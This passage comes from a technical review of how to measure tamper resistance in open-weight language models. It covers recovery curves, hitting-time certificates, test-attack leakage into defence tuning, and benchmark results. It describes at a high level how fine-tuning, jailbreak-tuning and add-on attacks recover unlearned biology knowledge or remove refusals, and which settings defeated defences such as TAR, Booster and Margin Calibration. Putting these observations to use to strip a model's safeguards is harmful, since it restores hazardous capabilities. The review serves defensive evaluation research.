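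Counting this way also changes which attack is strongest. Suppose a 1,000-step version succeeds 45 percent of the time. It beats a single 500-step run, but two 500-step runs use the same number of steps and succeed at least once 51 percent of the time. A tester who never counts retries would plot the weaker attack. These figures assume that runs fail independently, which is reasonable if the failures come from the order of the examples and wrong if they come from bad settings.

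The budget's unit also affects how many times an attacker can retry. Five runs on five machines take no longer than one, so a time limit barely restricts retries, while a limit on total compute does.

The search for good settings is harder to place on the curve. A tester who tries forty settings at 500 steps each uses 20,000 steps to find one that works, but once somebody publishes those settings, the next attacker needs only 500. The plot should therefore place each attack at the compute needed to run it, and the text should state how much compute the search used. Rosati and colleagues use a similar rule in their theory, counting only the training steps that follow any preparation of the model and requiring a separate figure for the preparation.

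### Averaging the curve into one number

Ranking many models in a table requires one number for each, and the area under the curve is the obvious candidate. Dahlgren and Muhamed argue for it by comparing a model that keeps its safeguards for 400 steps and then collapses with one that fails at step 50. The first is much more resistant, but a test at the end would not distinguish them.

Their measure, the tamper resistance integral, combines safety and ability at each step t of the attack:

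$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T \text{Safety}(t)\cdot\text{Capability}(t)\,dt$$

Safety is one minus accuracy on WMDP biology, and capability is the average accuracy on three general tests. The score multiplies the two at each moment so that a model can't do well by being safe at one time and capable at another. Each of eleven models was attacked in four ways, for 500 steps per attack, and tested every 100 steps on 100 fixed questions per benchmark.

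| Rank | Model | Added defence | Integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phi-3-Mini | None | 0.358 |
| 2 | Qwen3 1.7B | None | 0.334 |
| 3 | Llama 3 8B | Latent adversarial training | 0.321 |
| 4 | Llama 3.2 3B | None | 0.320 |
| 5 | Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.316 |
| 6 | Llama 3 8B | Representation rerouting | 0.297 |
| 7 | Qwen3 4B | None | 0.284 |
| 8 | Qwen3 0.6B | None | 0.277 |
| 9 | Gemma 2 2B | None | 0.212 |
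| 10 | Llama 3.2 1B | None | 0.194 |
| 11 | Llama 3 8B | TAR | 0.145 |

The formula as written sums over 500 steps, so it would give values in the hundreds for a typical model. Values below 1 mean the table reports an average over the run, which is easier to read.

Phi-3-Mini ranks first without any defence, which is odd for a measure of tamper resistance. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that its robustness comes from its carefully chosen synthetic training data. A simpler explanation may be that the formula rewards a low score on hazardous biology and a high score elsewhere, whether or not the attack changed either of them. An undefended model that scores 50 percent on WMDP and 70 percent on the general tests, and that the attack doesn't affect, gets 0.35. A model with the same general ability also gets 0.35 if its defence fails completely and its WMDP score climbs steadily from 25 to 75 percent.

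The bottom of the table is also misleading. The TAR model's average safety was 0.917, so it answered about 8 percent of the hazardous questions correctly, far below the 25 percent expected from guessing. It averaged 14 percent on the general tests. These scores suggest that the model was no longer producing answers the software could mark. Random guessing on four-option tests would score higher, at 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19. Dahlgren and Muhamed report the collapse in ability, and TAR belongs last, but a reader who saw only the integral could not tell a useless model from one that had relearned everything.

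Small differences in the ranking mean little. Halving the batch size on Llama 3.1 8B changed its integral by 0.022, while the model with latent adversarial training leads that undefended model by 0.005. Llama 3.1 8B is also the wrong baseline, since the defended models derive from Llama 3 8B, and the table omits the original Llama 3 8B. Large differences are safer to rely on, since Dahlgren and Muhamed found that the top three models did well under all four attacks.

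Testing every 100 steps can't distinguish a model that fails at step 5 from one that fails at step 95, although the argument for the integral rests on such differences. Which method scores higher can also depend on when the attack ends. If the invented methods' general ability stays equal and the average covers only the safety part, A scores 0.56 and B 0.54 over 500 steps, but A scores 0.42 and B 0.49 over 5,000 steps.

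Tang and Khanna use a recovery area that avoids some of these problems. They measure p_t, the probability that a model gives to the forgotten answers, at t = 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, and rescale it:

$$y_t = \frac{p_t - p_0}{p_{\text{FT}} - p_0}$$

Here p₀ is the unlearned model's value before the attack, and p_FT is the value for the original model, which had been fine-tuned on the material. Each model's recovery starts at 0 and reaches 1 when the removed knowledge is fully recovered. The recovery area is the average height of this curve with the eight tests spaced equally, which amounts to using a logarithmic axis and gives early recovery proper weight.

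One study added a training term to three existing methods on TOFU. The term pushes a model's activations on forget-set text away from its activations on retain-set text. A smaller area under the recovery curve means more resistance.

| Base method | Recovery area without the term | With the term |
|---|---|---|
| SimNPO (mean of three seeds) | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| GradDiff | 0.383 | 0.130 |
| NPO | 0.068 | 0.077 |

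For SimNPO, the term reduced the area in all three seeds. Tang and Khanna claim only what the results support, writing that the term "slows relearning rather than preventing it". At the term's default strength, the model's replies to forgotten questions were often gibberish. At about a third of that strength, the replies were slightly more coherent than without the term, and the area was even lower, at 0.212. This makes it less likely that the model resisted relearning only because it was broken.

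The area under the recovery curve measures each model's recovery from its own unlearned level, so it leaves out any knowledge that remained before the attack. By this measure, NPO looks like the most resistant method by far, and Tang and Khanna say that it barely relearns at all. But in their main results, from separately trained models of the same size, the NPO model still gave the forgotten answers an average probability of 0.36 before any attack, three times as much as the SimNPO model.

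An area of 0.07 can also describe very different curves. A model that showed no recovery for 32 steps and then recovered completely by step 64 would score 0.07, because its curve would rise only in the last of the seven intervals and fill half of that interval. All the attacks used the same learning rate and stopped at 64 steps, so the area for NPO doesn't show whether the curve was about to rise.

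In the invented example, the comparison between A and B depends on the largest budget tested and the baseline from which recovery is measured. With tests at 0, 50, 500 and 5,000 steps, the recovery area is 0.49 for A and 0.43 for B, so B is better. If the tester stops at 500 steps, A gets 0.30 and B gets 0.35, so A is better. If the tester keeps all four budgets but measures from chance, A gets 0.52 and B gets 0.50, so they are nearly tied. A paper that reports an area should therefore also print the curve, or at least the accuracy at each budget, so that readers can recalculate the area with other choices.

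### The case for a single budget

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* instead tests every model at one budget. The attack fine-tunes a small add-on for five passes over 50 documents from the forget set, with a learning rate from the low end of the range other papers use. If each document is one training example, that is about 63 updates.

The argument for a small, fixed budget is that when a relearning attack uses little text and few steps, recovery reflects how easily the knowledge returns and not how much computing the tester used. Using the same budget on every model also makes the results comparable. These are good reasons to include a small budget, and the invented example supports them. Its never-trained reference barely improves in 50 steps, so whatever an unlearned model regains by then is mostly knowledge it had retained.

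TRIAGE's ranking of the methods is a problem because a stronger attack would recover more from every model, but not by the same amount. Going from 50 to 500 steps raises A's accuracy by 22 points and B's by 4. The ranking at 50 steps is correct for that budget, but an attacker can continue. Real defences can also fail between two budgets, as TAR sometimes did between 500 and 1,000 steps.

Gains at one budget should also be reported alongside the scores themselves. TRIAGE attacked eleven unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The attack recovered 27 points for RMU and 30 for a variant of it, but at most 0.6 points for three methods that had hardly changed the model and at most 1.2 for three that had wrecked it. Ranked by gain alone, these six methods would look the most resistant. TRIAGE uses other measurements to separate these cases. Reporting recovery as a percentage of the distance from chance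 to the original score would identify the methods that hardly changed the model without those measurements, because a model that still has its original score is at 100 percent before the attack starts.

Running time is a weak reason to test only one attacker budget. In the TRIAGE experiments, each unlearning run of up to 500 updates took 10 to 15 minutes, and analysing each of the smaller models took two to three hours. An attack ten times as long as the one in TRIAGE would take about as long as the unlearning, plus the time to retest the model.

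### Whether a proof could replace the measurements

A recovery curve covers only the attacks that somebody has tried, however far a tester extends it. A proof could cover the others, but proving that the information has been removed, which many papers treat as the goal, would not be enough. Rosati and colleagues show that a model without the information is not necessarily slow to relearn it.

They start by defining a hitting time, the number of training steps that an attack a needs to reach a chosen level:

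$$\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta; a) = \min\{\,t : \mathbb{E}_a[\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)] \le \epsilon\,\}$$

Here θ stands for the released weights, θ_t for the weights after t steps, and ℒ for the model's average error on the attacker's data. An attack succeeds when ℒ falls to ε, and its hitting time is infinite if that never happens.

A hitting time is found by fixing a recovery level and looking up the budget at which the curve reaches it. In the invented example, B reaches 50 percent recovery at 50 steps, A at about 140 and the reference at about 3,400, so A is more resistant than B at that level. The order reverses at 60 percent recovery, which A reaches at about 215 steps and B at 500. A hitting time is therefore as sensitive to the chosen level as a single test is to the chosen budget.

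The symbol 𝔼 means that the error is averaged over the attack's random choices, so a model can have a long hitting time and still be vulnerable to repeated attempts. Suppose the error drops to 0 in 30 percent of runs and stays at 2 in the rest. The average is 1.4, so the hitting time is infinite for any error level below 1.4, although an attacker with five tries will probably succeed.

A certificate, in their terms, is a lower bound on the hitting time that someone can compute from a property of the released model:

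$$B(\gamma(\theta)) \;\le\; \min_{a \in \mathfrak{A}} \tau^{\epsilon}(\theta; a)$$

where γ is the property and 𝔄 the family of attacks that the certificate covers. The property they examine is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another and is zero when the two are independent. They look at two versions. One is the information that the weights carry about the removed data, which filtering reduces. The other is the information that the model's internal activations carry about the right answers, which is closer to what unlearning aims at.

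A very small model is enough to show the difficulty. The input X is either −1 or +1, the right answer Y equals X, and the model computes aX with a single weight a. The developer releases it with a = 0, so that it outputs 0 whatever the input and reveals nothing at all about the answer. The error on any example is

$$\mathcal{L}(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$$

and its slope at a = 0 is −1. One training step of size 1 moves the weight to a = 1, where every answer is right. The same model can come out of training on perfectly filtered data, so both kinds of information are zero, and the hitting time is one step.

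A bound that depends only on information must hold for every model with the same amount of information. This model recovers in one step with zero information, so the bound can't guarantee more than one step in that case. The example doesn't show that real unlearned models recover in one step. This model learned the answer from the attacker's data, as any never-trained reference could, but it started with an input that made the task easy.

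Information doesn't determine the outcome in the other direction either. If the model computes abX with two weights, then a = 0, b = 1 and a = 0, b = 0 both reveal nothing. One step from the first gives perfect answers, but at the second both slopes are zero, so the attack never moves. The second release isn't really protected, since an attacker can nudge the weights before starting, but an unlearning method could produce either release and get the same information score.

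Large networks can usually represent the same function with many different sets of weights. For example, if an output depends only on the product of two weights, 2 × 3 and 6 × 1 give identical outputs, but a small training step changes the second product almost three times as fast (6² + 1² = 37 compared with 2² + 3² = 13). Because all equivalent forms of a model contain the same information, a certificate based on information must hold for the form that relearns fastest.

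To show that this matters in practice, Rosati and colleagues trained O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models on most of the WMDP biology questions for 293 steps, each in its released form and in one equivalent form. The figures are percent accuracies, averaged over three seeds.

| Model | Trained questions | 100 held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9 | 60.0 |
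| Unfiltered, slower equivalent form | 61.5 | 42.7 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Filtered, faster equivalent form | 69.3 | 54.0 |

They conclude that filtering may do little or nothing for tamper resistance once one allows for such changes of form. The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that strong. On the held-out questions, the filtered model's faster form is still 6 points behind the unfiltered model. They also tried no faster form of the unfiltered model, so they compared the best attack on the filtered model with an ordinary attack on the unfiltered one. The filtered model's 45.3 percent is about what it would score by learning to pick the longest answer. The attack, 293 steps on test questions, is also much smaller than the one O'Brien and colleagues based their claim on.

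The narrower finding holds up. Changing the model's form without changing its behaviour uses none of the attacker's budget, yet it closed more than half of the gap on held-out questions or reversed it. Attackers can try such changes, so testers looking for the strongest attack at each budget should include them in the settings they test.

Rosati and colleagues state the limits of their theorem more carefully than those of their experiment. The theorem covers fine-tuning, not guarantees about prompts, and rules out only certificates based on information alone. Removing information may still slow an attack. A certificate could also be useful if every equivalent form of a model were slow to relearn, but a proof of that would have to bound the attack's progress at every step, including how the model's sensitivity to training changes along the way.

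Under certain conditions on how strongly training changes the model's outputs, the remaining error after t steps is provably at most (1 − ημ)^t times the initial error, where η is the learning rate and μ measures how steep the error surface is. If ημ is 0.05, the error falls to a tenth or less within 45 steps. This guarantees that the attacker can recover that much by then, but it doesn't give the defender a minimum number of steps that recovery must take.

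Guarantees for the defender do exist under specific assumptions about the attack, and Rosati and colleagues cite their own earlier work on them. Such a result would be worth having next to a curve, because the two limit the same quantity from opposite sides. If a tester finds an attack in the family that reaches the level in t steps on average, then

$$B \;\le\; \min_{a \in \mathfrak{A}} \tau^{\epsilon}(\theta; a) \;\le\; t$$

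A certificate would raise the lower bound on the budget an attacker needs to recover the knowledge, and better attacks lower the upper bound. If a defence comes only with evidence that the information is gone, the lower bound stays at a single step.

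## Keeping test attacks out of defence tuning

When a defence has no certificate, the evidence for it comes from the attacks people have run against it. An attack is weak evidence if the designers used it to build the defence, because surviving it shows little about whether the model would survive other attacks. Designers therefore have to keep the attacks that test a robustness claim out of defence tuning, just as benchmark builders keep test questions out of training data.

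### How a test attack leaks into a defence

Test attacks leak into defence tuning most obviously when the defence is trained against them. Training against simulated attacks, as TAR does, is a reasonable way to build a defence, but those attacks can't then be used to test it. Leaks can also be accidental, as when a software fault made TAR's test attacks reuse orderings of examples from its training.

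Test attacks can also shape a defence less visibly, through the choice of settings. An automatic search may try dozens of learning rates and forgetting strengths, attack each resulting model, and keep the one that holds up best. The defence is then fitted to the attack, even though no training step uses it.

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) openly describe such a search in *RepSelect*. Their unlearning method, also called RepSelect, tries to edit only the parts of a model's internal representations that are specific to the forget set. They gave it and five rival methods, including RMU and NPO, 30 trials each. In every trial they unlearned the model, fine-tuned it for ten passes over the attacker's data, and measured how probable the removed answers had become. The search minimised that probability, and the headline results use the same measure after the same attack. The comparison between methods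 is fair because they all got the same treatment. But each result comes from a model selected for doing well on that test, so it is probably better than the same model would get on a different test.

They also tested few-shot prompting, in which the attacker puts a few worked examples before the question. For this test they ran a separate five-trial search that minimised recovery by prompting. The figures for prompting and fine-tuning therefore come from different models, each tuned to resist the attack it was tested against, but a developer can release only one model, which will face both kinds of attacker.

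*Crossing the Margin Cliff* contains a milder case. Its method, Margin Calibration, is a short round of extra training after unlearning. It lowers the margin of each forgotten word, which is how strongly the model favours that word over the likeliest alternative. The method's settings come from a study of five unlearning methods on the smallest model, scored under the same 20-example fine-tuning attack that produces the headline result. The score is the overlap between the model's answers and the true ones, so lower is better.

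With the chosen settings, the five models averaged 0.184 after the attack, compared with 0.439 without Margin Calibration. At least two alternatives in the study did better, at 0.157 and 0.169, and changing any one setting moved the average by no more than 0.04. Fitting the settings to the attack therefore can't explain the gain of 0.255. The study then used the same settings on larger models and a benchmark of news articles. Any designer who has run a search over settings already has the numbers to compare the gain with the variation between settings.

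A third leak happens when designers choose which model to publish or report. RepSelect's main chart shows the mean of the best ten of thirty trials. If trials differed only by luck, that mean would still be about one standard deviation better than a typical trial. Sondej and colleagues point out this problem and add a chart of the median trial, in which the rivals achieve almost no unlearning in most settings and RepSelect keeps most of its advantage. So the selection doesn't explain the ranking. But a developer would release the best trial, and that model should be judged by its score on an attack that wasn't used to pick it.

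Finally, the test questions can leak into the unlearning data. Sondej and colleagues took 189 biology questions from WMDP, had GPT-4.1 write short sentences stating each answer, and unlearned three sentences per question. The attacker then trained on the sentences from half of the questions and was scored on the other half, which it had not seen, as the test by Deeb and Roger requires. But the unlearning data also covered the scored questions. A real developer doesn't know which questions a future attacker will ask, so the score shows that the model lost the listed facts but not whether it lost the rest of the subject. Holding some questions out of the unlearning data and scoring the attack on them would test that.

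Some benchmarks let test questions leak into defence tuning. On TOFU, the tester scores the attacked model on the forget-set questions, leaving out the few the attacker trained on. A method could therefore score well by learning to answer those particular questions badly. Testers can make this harder by rewording the questions or by asking for linked facts, as Hu and colleagues did with book titles.

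### Separate attacks for building, choosing and testing

Designers can close these routes by sorting their attacks into three groups before they start. They may do anything they like with the development attacks, including training against them. They use the selection attacks to choose settings, random seeds and the checkpoint to release. The final attacks they leave alone until the released weights are fixed. In symbols,

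$$h^* = \arg\min_h \; \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{sel}}} R(a(\theta_h)), \qquad \text{reported recovery} = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{test}}} R(a(\theta_{h^*}))$$

where θ_h is the model that the designers get from settings h and the development attacks, a(θ_h) is that model after attack a, and R is recovery. The choice of h should also respect a floor on general ability, or the search will favour broken models. The left-hand formula is a choice and the right-hand one a measurement, and the leaks described above all come from using one set of attacks for both.

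The questions need to be split in the same way. If a designer holds out an attack but scores it on the 95 questions that guided the search, the defence has still been tuned on the questions used to test it.

Running the final test once means that the defence doesn't change afterwards, however many settings the attacker tries. The attacker should search over settings as hard as the threat model allows, and the designers should report whatever the result is. If they dislike the result and revise the defence, the final attacks have become selection attacks and the next version needs new ones. If a weak defence has a 10 percent chance of passing the final test by luck, ten independent rounds of revising and retesting on the same attacks give it a 65 percent chance of passing at least once.

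An attack can be both held-out, meaning that the defence was developed without information from the attack, and adaptive, meaning that the attack was designed using information about the defence. The cleanest order is to freeze the defence, study how it works, and then design an attack against it.

### How different the final attacks should be

A test attack can differ slightly or greatly from the attacks used to tune a defence. If designers tuned a defence against fine-tuning at two learning rates, a test at a rate between them shows little beyond the fact that the defence doesn't depend on those exact rates. The attack still changes the same weights with the same kind of update on the same text, so the defence will probably still work. Training a small add-on instead of all the weights changes which parts of the model the attack can modify. So does altering activations, and a prompt search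 changes no weights at all. Each of these is a family of attacks, and a defence that withstands a family left out of its tuning does something more general than block one way of recovering the removed knowledge.

TAR, for example, withstood many variations on full fine-tuning but not the two attacks that trained an add-on.

Settings inside a family can matter more than this suggests, however. The 20-example attack in *Crossing the Margin Cliff* trains an add-on of rank 8, where the rank determines how many weights the add-on has. Another test used rank 32, which makes the add-on four times as large:

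| Overlap with the true answers after the attack | Rank 8 | Rank 32 |
|---|---|---|
| SimNPO, unprotected | 0.458 | 0.438 |
| SimNPO with Margin Calibration | 0.025 | 0.272 |
| Average of five methods, unprotected | 0.439 | 0.406 |
| Average of five methods with Margin Calibration | 0.184 | 0.257 |

Margin Calibration still lowers recovery for all five methods at rank 32, as the paper points out. But its average advantage shrinks from 0.255 to 0.149, and the attack recovers about as much from the SimNPO model, which had looked nearly immune, as from the others. The larger add-on recovers slightly less from unprotected models and clearly more from protected ones. A tester who chose the attack's settings on an unprotected model would have kept rank 8 and missed this, so the search for settings has to run against the defended model.

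A new attack family also adds less when results from other attacks predict how well it will work. Che and colleagues found that resistance to their eleven attacks varied along only a few dimensions, so a model's resistance to some of them was a good guide to its resistance to the rest. The success of attacks on activations and weights predicted, and usually overestimated, the success of held-out prompt attacks. Che and colleagues also found that 16 steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo leading unlearning methods.

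Which attack family designers hold out therefore matters. Prompt attacks recovered much less than fine-tuning from most of the models, so designers who develop against fine-tuning and test on prompts make the final test easier than their development work, even though they have held out a whole family. Developing against prompts and holding out fine-tuning gives a harder test.

Che and colleagues observed the prediction in existing models and models they made, and tuning can make it unreliable. If designers tune a model to lower its score on the predicting attack, that score may fall while its scores on the other attacks stay the same.

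### Nine attacks on 21 models

Most of the evidence on how defences fare against attacks their designers didn't choose comes from benchmarks. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built one called *TAMPERBENCH* for open-weight models and ran it on 21 Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with up to eight billion weights. Five of these were versions of one Llama 3 model with added defences, including TAR, and for these they used the weights released by the defences' designers.

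The benchmark is about refusal. A refusal-trained model still has the knowledge, so an attack only has to stop it refusing. Hossain and colleagues list as a limitation that the benchmark leaves out what they call ignorance-based defences, which include unlearning.

Their nine attacks were:

- fine-tuning on harmless data, either on all the weights or on an add-on, to imitate honest users;
- fine-tuning on harmful data in the same two ways, and once more with data in other languages;
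- three kinds of jailbreak-tuning, which trains the model to comply when a request comes with a particular trick;
- an attack on the model's internal representations that leaves the weights as they are.

An automatic search tried 40 settings for each pair of model and attack, for a total of 7,560 attacks. A grader scored the attacked model's replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the reply was. The search then kept the most harmful model among those that had lost no more than 10 percent of their original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

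The strongest attack on each of the 21 models gave a harmfulness score above 0.74, and undefended models with seven or eight billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the strongest attack on 14 of the 21, averaging 0.84. Plain fine-tuning on harmful data was close behind, at 0.82 when it changed all the weights and 0.81 when it trained only an add-on. An attacker who knew nothing about a model's defences would have done almost as well with plain fine-tuning.

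The limit on how much ability a model may lose changes which attacks count as successful. Without it, the search found settings that raised Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score but cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59 to 18 percent. A model in this state complies with any request but can give little useful help.

The same concern applies to low scores. The smallest models scored as somewhat less harmful after attack, but when Hossain and colleagues split the score into parts, they found that these models refused about as rarely as larger ones and gave vaguer answers. TAR had the lowest worst-case score of the defended models they discuss, 0.12 below the undefended Llama. Part of that reduction was real, since TAR still refused 38 percent of harmful requests on average after malicious attacks, compared with 10 percent for the undefended model. But TAR scored about 18 percent on MMLU-Pro before any attack,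 compared with 45 percent for the undefended model, and the 10 percent limit counts only ability lost in the attack, not ability the defence had already removed.

Smaller runs suggest that larger models don't resist fine-tuning attacks any better. With 30 trials and 64 harmful examples, fine-tuning brought Llama 3 70B to 0.93 and Qwen3-32B to 0.86, both higher than the 8-billion-parameter versions under the same type of attack.

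The figure of 0.74 does not directly measure how much knowledge an attacker can recover from an unlearned model. Making a model stop refusing is probably easier than restoring facts it has really lost. The method of searching hard for attacks on each defended model, and discarding those that break the model, still applies to unlearning. Using a single setting for each attack could have made every defence look better than it was.

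### Defences tuned on a weakened attack

Hossain and colleagues also ran the closest thing in this literature to a controlled experiment on leakage. Several defences in their collection had done badly against harmful fine-tuning, and some had come from designers with a weaker attacker in mind. So they made a weak version of the attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2 percent harmful examples in the data, and tuned two defences on it. One was Booster, which trains a model to blunt the effect of harmful updates. The other was TAR-V, a second team's implementation of TAR. The experiment had three stages:

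1. For each of three eight-billion-weight models, they ran a 40-trial search on the undefended model to find the strongest settings of the weak attack.
2. They tried many settings of each defence against that fixed attack and kept whichever left the model least harmful.
3. They attacked the tuned models again, with a fresh search over settings for both the weak attack and the full-strength one.

Of the six combinations of defence and model, they single out three for their improvement under the weak attack. The figures are harmfulness scores after the attack:

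| Defence and model | Weak attack, before tuning | Weak attack, after tuning | Full-strength attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booster on Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.82 or more |
| Booster on Llama 3 8B, base version | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.82 or more |
| TAR-V on Llama 3 8B, chat version | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.82 or more |

Against the full-strength attack, no configuration of either defence on any of the three models scored below 0.82, tuned or untuned.

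Tuning did improve the defences. The third stage searched afresh for attack settings, so the 0.07 for Booster on Qwen3-8B reflects the strongest version of the weak attack found in 40 trials, not one learning rate that happened to favour the defence. In five of the six combinations, the tuned defence also reduced the model's general ability less than the default one did. This could be useful to a company that offers fine-tuning as a service, filters its customers' data and worries about the 2 percent that gets through.

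If Booster had reported only the weak attack, it would have shown a fall from 0.56 to 0.07 after a proper search, and the claim that the model resists harmful fine-tuning would have looked well supported. The claim failed completely under the full-strength attack, which belonged to the same family but used more steps and a larger share of harmful data. Tuning also made the weak attack a poor guide to the strong one. Before tuning, the score of 0.56 under the weak attack was at least a warning about the strong one. Afterwards, the score was 0.07, although the model was just as easy to corrupt.

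Hossain and colleagues are more optimistic and take their result as a sign that their toolkit can help people discover better defences. It may, but the toolkit puts the nine attacks and the searches over attack and defence settings in one public package, and designers who use it to improve a defence will naturally tune on the attacks later used to score it. The nine attacks were a fair test of the study's five released defences only because those defences existed first. Future papers that use such a benchmark should list which of the benchmark's attacks the designers looked at before they froze the model, and the people who run the benchmark could add new attacks regularly or keep a few private.

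### When designers attack their own defence

Both of the unlearning papers discussed here include an adaptive attack, and in both it did worse than plain fine-tuning.

Sondej and colleagues built theirs from their explanation of why RepSelect works. When they simulated a fine-tuning attack on a Llama model, about a third of the change (34 percent, within the part of the model's representations they analysed) fell along the 50 directions in which the forget set varies most. Those directions mostly carry common vocabulary such as "virus" and "outbreak". Rival methods put 33 to 41 percent of their own edits there, so an attacker undoes them almost by default. RepSelect puts about 6 percent there and makes most of its edits along rarer directions. An attacker who knows this could steer fine-tuning towards the rarer directions as well, and the adaptive attack did exactly that. These are the average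 probabilities that the models give to each word of the removed material, which was either hazardous biology or replies that encourage cruelty to animals:

| Model and removed material | Original, no attack | RepSelect, no attack | RepSelect, plain fine-tuning | RepSelect, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, biology | 0.160 | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, animal abuse | 0.156 | 0.128 | 0.178 | 0.138 |
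| Qwen3.5 9B, biology | 0.067 | 0.023 | 0.034 | 0.025 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, animal abuse | 0.128 | 0.090 | 0.183 | 0.102 |

They conclude that knowing the defence brings the attacker no advantage, and that a rational attacker would choose standard fine-tuning, which RepSelect withstands.

In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, the adaptive attacker trains the model to raise the margin that Margin Calibration had lowered. The overlap score averaged 0.154 after this attack and 0.179 after generic relearning. The paper takes this as evidence that the gain doesn't depend on the attacker being unaware of the defence.

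The checklist by Carlini and colleagues, which treats it as a warning sign when a better-equipped attack does worse, points to another reading. An attacker who knows the defence can still run plain fine-tuning, so the best informed attack is at least as strong as the best uninformed one:

$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{informed}}} R(a) \;\ge\; \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{uninformed}}} R(a)$$

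When an adaptive attack is weaker than a non-adaptive one, its designers have found one use of their knowledge of the defence that doesn't help. Other uses may help, and the attack may work badly.

Some features of the RepSelect attack favour this second reading. It is plain fine-tuning with part of every update damped, which restricts the attacker without giving them anything new. It also recovered little from the rival methods. On Qwen3.5 9B, RMU had cut the probability of the animal-abuse replies from 0.128 to 0.034, and the adaptive attack raised it only to 0.048, recovering about 15 percent of the loss, although Sondej and colleagues report that rivals have almost no protection against plain fine-tuning on this kind of material. This evidence is imperfect, because the attack targets the directions that RepSelect edits, and RMU acts elsewhere. Against this reading, Sondej and colleagues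 tuned the attack's learning rate until recovery levelled off within ten passes, which is more care than many designers take, and they invite others to design further attacks.

The word "withstands" also needs qualifying. On biology, plain fine-tuning recovered 11 percent of what the Llama model had lost, a strong result against this attack. On animal abuse, it raised both models above the original's pre-attack level. Fine-tuning on animal-abuse replies would raise the original's score too, so the fairer comparison is with the original after the same attack. On that comparison, Sondej and colleagues put the remaining reduction in likelihood at 13 percent per word. They note that this compounds, since 0.87 to the power of 50 is about 0.001, so a 50-word reply becomes about a thousand times less likely. But that figure is for one exact reply, and an attacker could use any similar one.

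Several experiments could settle which reading is right:

- **Give the adaptive attack the same search as the plain one.** If plain fine-tuning gets 40 trials, so should its rival, with the defended model as the target.
- **Publish the training loss of both attacks.** A much higher loss for the adaptive one would point to a badly optimised attack.
- **Try it where it ought to work.** The designers can weaken their own defence until plain fine-tuning half undoes it, then check whether the informed attack does better there. An attack built on a correct account of the defence should show some advantage in at least one such case.
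- **Combine the two.** An attacker could start with plain fine-tuning and add the informed step later, which avoids giving anything up.

The designers' reading would be much more convincing if several differently designed attacks passed these checks and still recovered no more than plain fine-tuning. On the smallest model, Margin Calibration also reduced the average score on a general usefulness measure from 0.27 to 0.11, and to zero for the version built on RMU. Attacks on a model this damaged may fail simply because little in it still works, and that explanation needs to be ruled out.

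### Whether modest effort is enough

Fabien Roger, who proposed the split-fact test with Deeb, has argued that designers can attack their own models much more easily by fine-tuning than by searching for jailbreaks. Finding good jailbreaks is laborious, but he expects even a little effort on fine-tuning attacks to be very productive, because defenders find it harder to patch them one at a time. He thinks good resistance to fine-tuning is hopeless against someone with full access and decent resources. On this view, elaborate adaptive attacks matter less than obvious variations, such as another learning rate, which broke RepNoise, or an add-on, which broke TAR.

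Much of the evidence supports his view. Forty trials of well-known attacks were enough to defeat all 21 models in the benchmark by Hossain and colleagues, and changing the add-on size raised the score of the SimNPO model with Margin Calibration from 0.025 to 0.272. None of these results required an adaptive attack in the demanding sense used for image classifiers.

The strongest opposing case is RepSelect on biology, where a tuned fine-tuning attack recovered little. On Roger's view, either the facts are gone from those models or a basic sweep over add-on sizes, schedules and numbers of steps will recover them. Testing this requires no new ideas, and the sweep would take no more compute than the search that tuned the defence.

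He also acknowledges a weakness in his argument, which is that fine-tuning is a good test for leftover knowledge only as long as defences against fine-tuning don't work. He imagines a model whose developer has hidden the hazardous knowledge behind a password and made the model very hard to fine-tune. Anyone with the password could get the knowledge out, so it would still be in the weights, but the fine-tuning test would wrongly indicate that it had been removed. The better a defence resists training, the less we can infer from a failed relearning attack about what the model still knows.

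If an unlearning method doesn't try to block training, a modest sweep of ordinary fine-tuning is probably most of the testing it needs. Defences like TAR are different, because they learn from whatever attacks the designers supply. Roger expected that TAR could learn to resist add-ons if its designers included them in the simulated attacks. He may well be right, but add-ons would then be development attacks, and the designers would need a different family of attacks for the final test.

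## Releasing weights so that outsiders can attack

Even when designers hold back some attacks for the final test, they choose and run those attacks themselves. Carlini and colleagues ask designers who have finished a defence to change their mindset completely and try as hard as they can to show that it fails. That is hard for people who have spent months making it work. Outsiders find it easier, but they can only attack models they have access to.

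### What a checkable release contains

The most important item to release is the defended checkpoint, the file of weights that the designers tested. With it, anyone can run new attacks on the same model using much less computing than it took to build. TAR's training simulates 48,000 attack steps (750 rounds of 64). In their public code repository, *tamper-resistance*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) recommend eight graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A tester who downloads the weights can use that computing for attacks instead.

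The other items answer questions that the weights alone leave open:

| Released item | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| Exact original model | Check that a failed attack works at all, and measure what the defence cost |
| Never-trained reference, if one exists | Separate recovered knowledge from knowledge that the attack taught |
| Training code and data | Repeat the defence with another seed or on another model, and look for forget-set text in the retain set |
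| Configurations, including any simulated attacks | See which attacks the defence has already met |
| Attack code and seeds | Reproduce the published result before changing anything |
| Raw results for each attack and seed | Find the worst case and recompute the averages |

The original has to be the exact one because developers give successive models similar names. Dahlgren and Muhamed compared defended versions of Llama 3 8B with an undefended Llama 3.1 8B. Files can also change while the name stays the same. Lapis Labs' page for the second TAR biology model, *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-TAR-Bio-v2*, listed five changes within about two months. Hugging Face, the site that hosts the TAR models, gives every change an identifier, which testers can quote to show which files they attacked.

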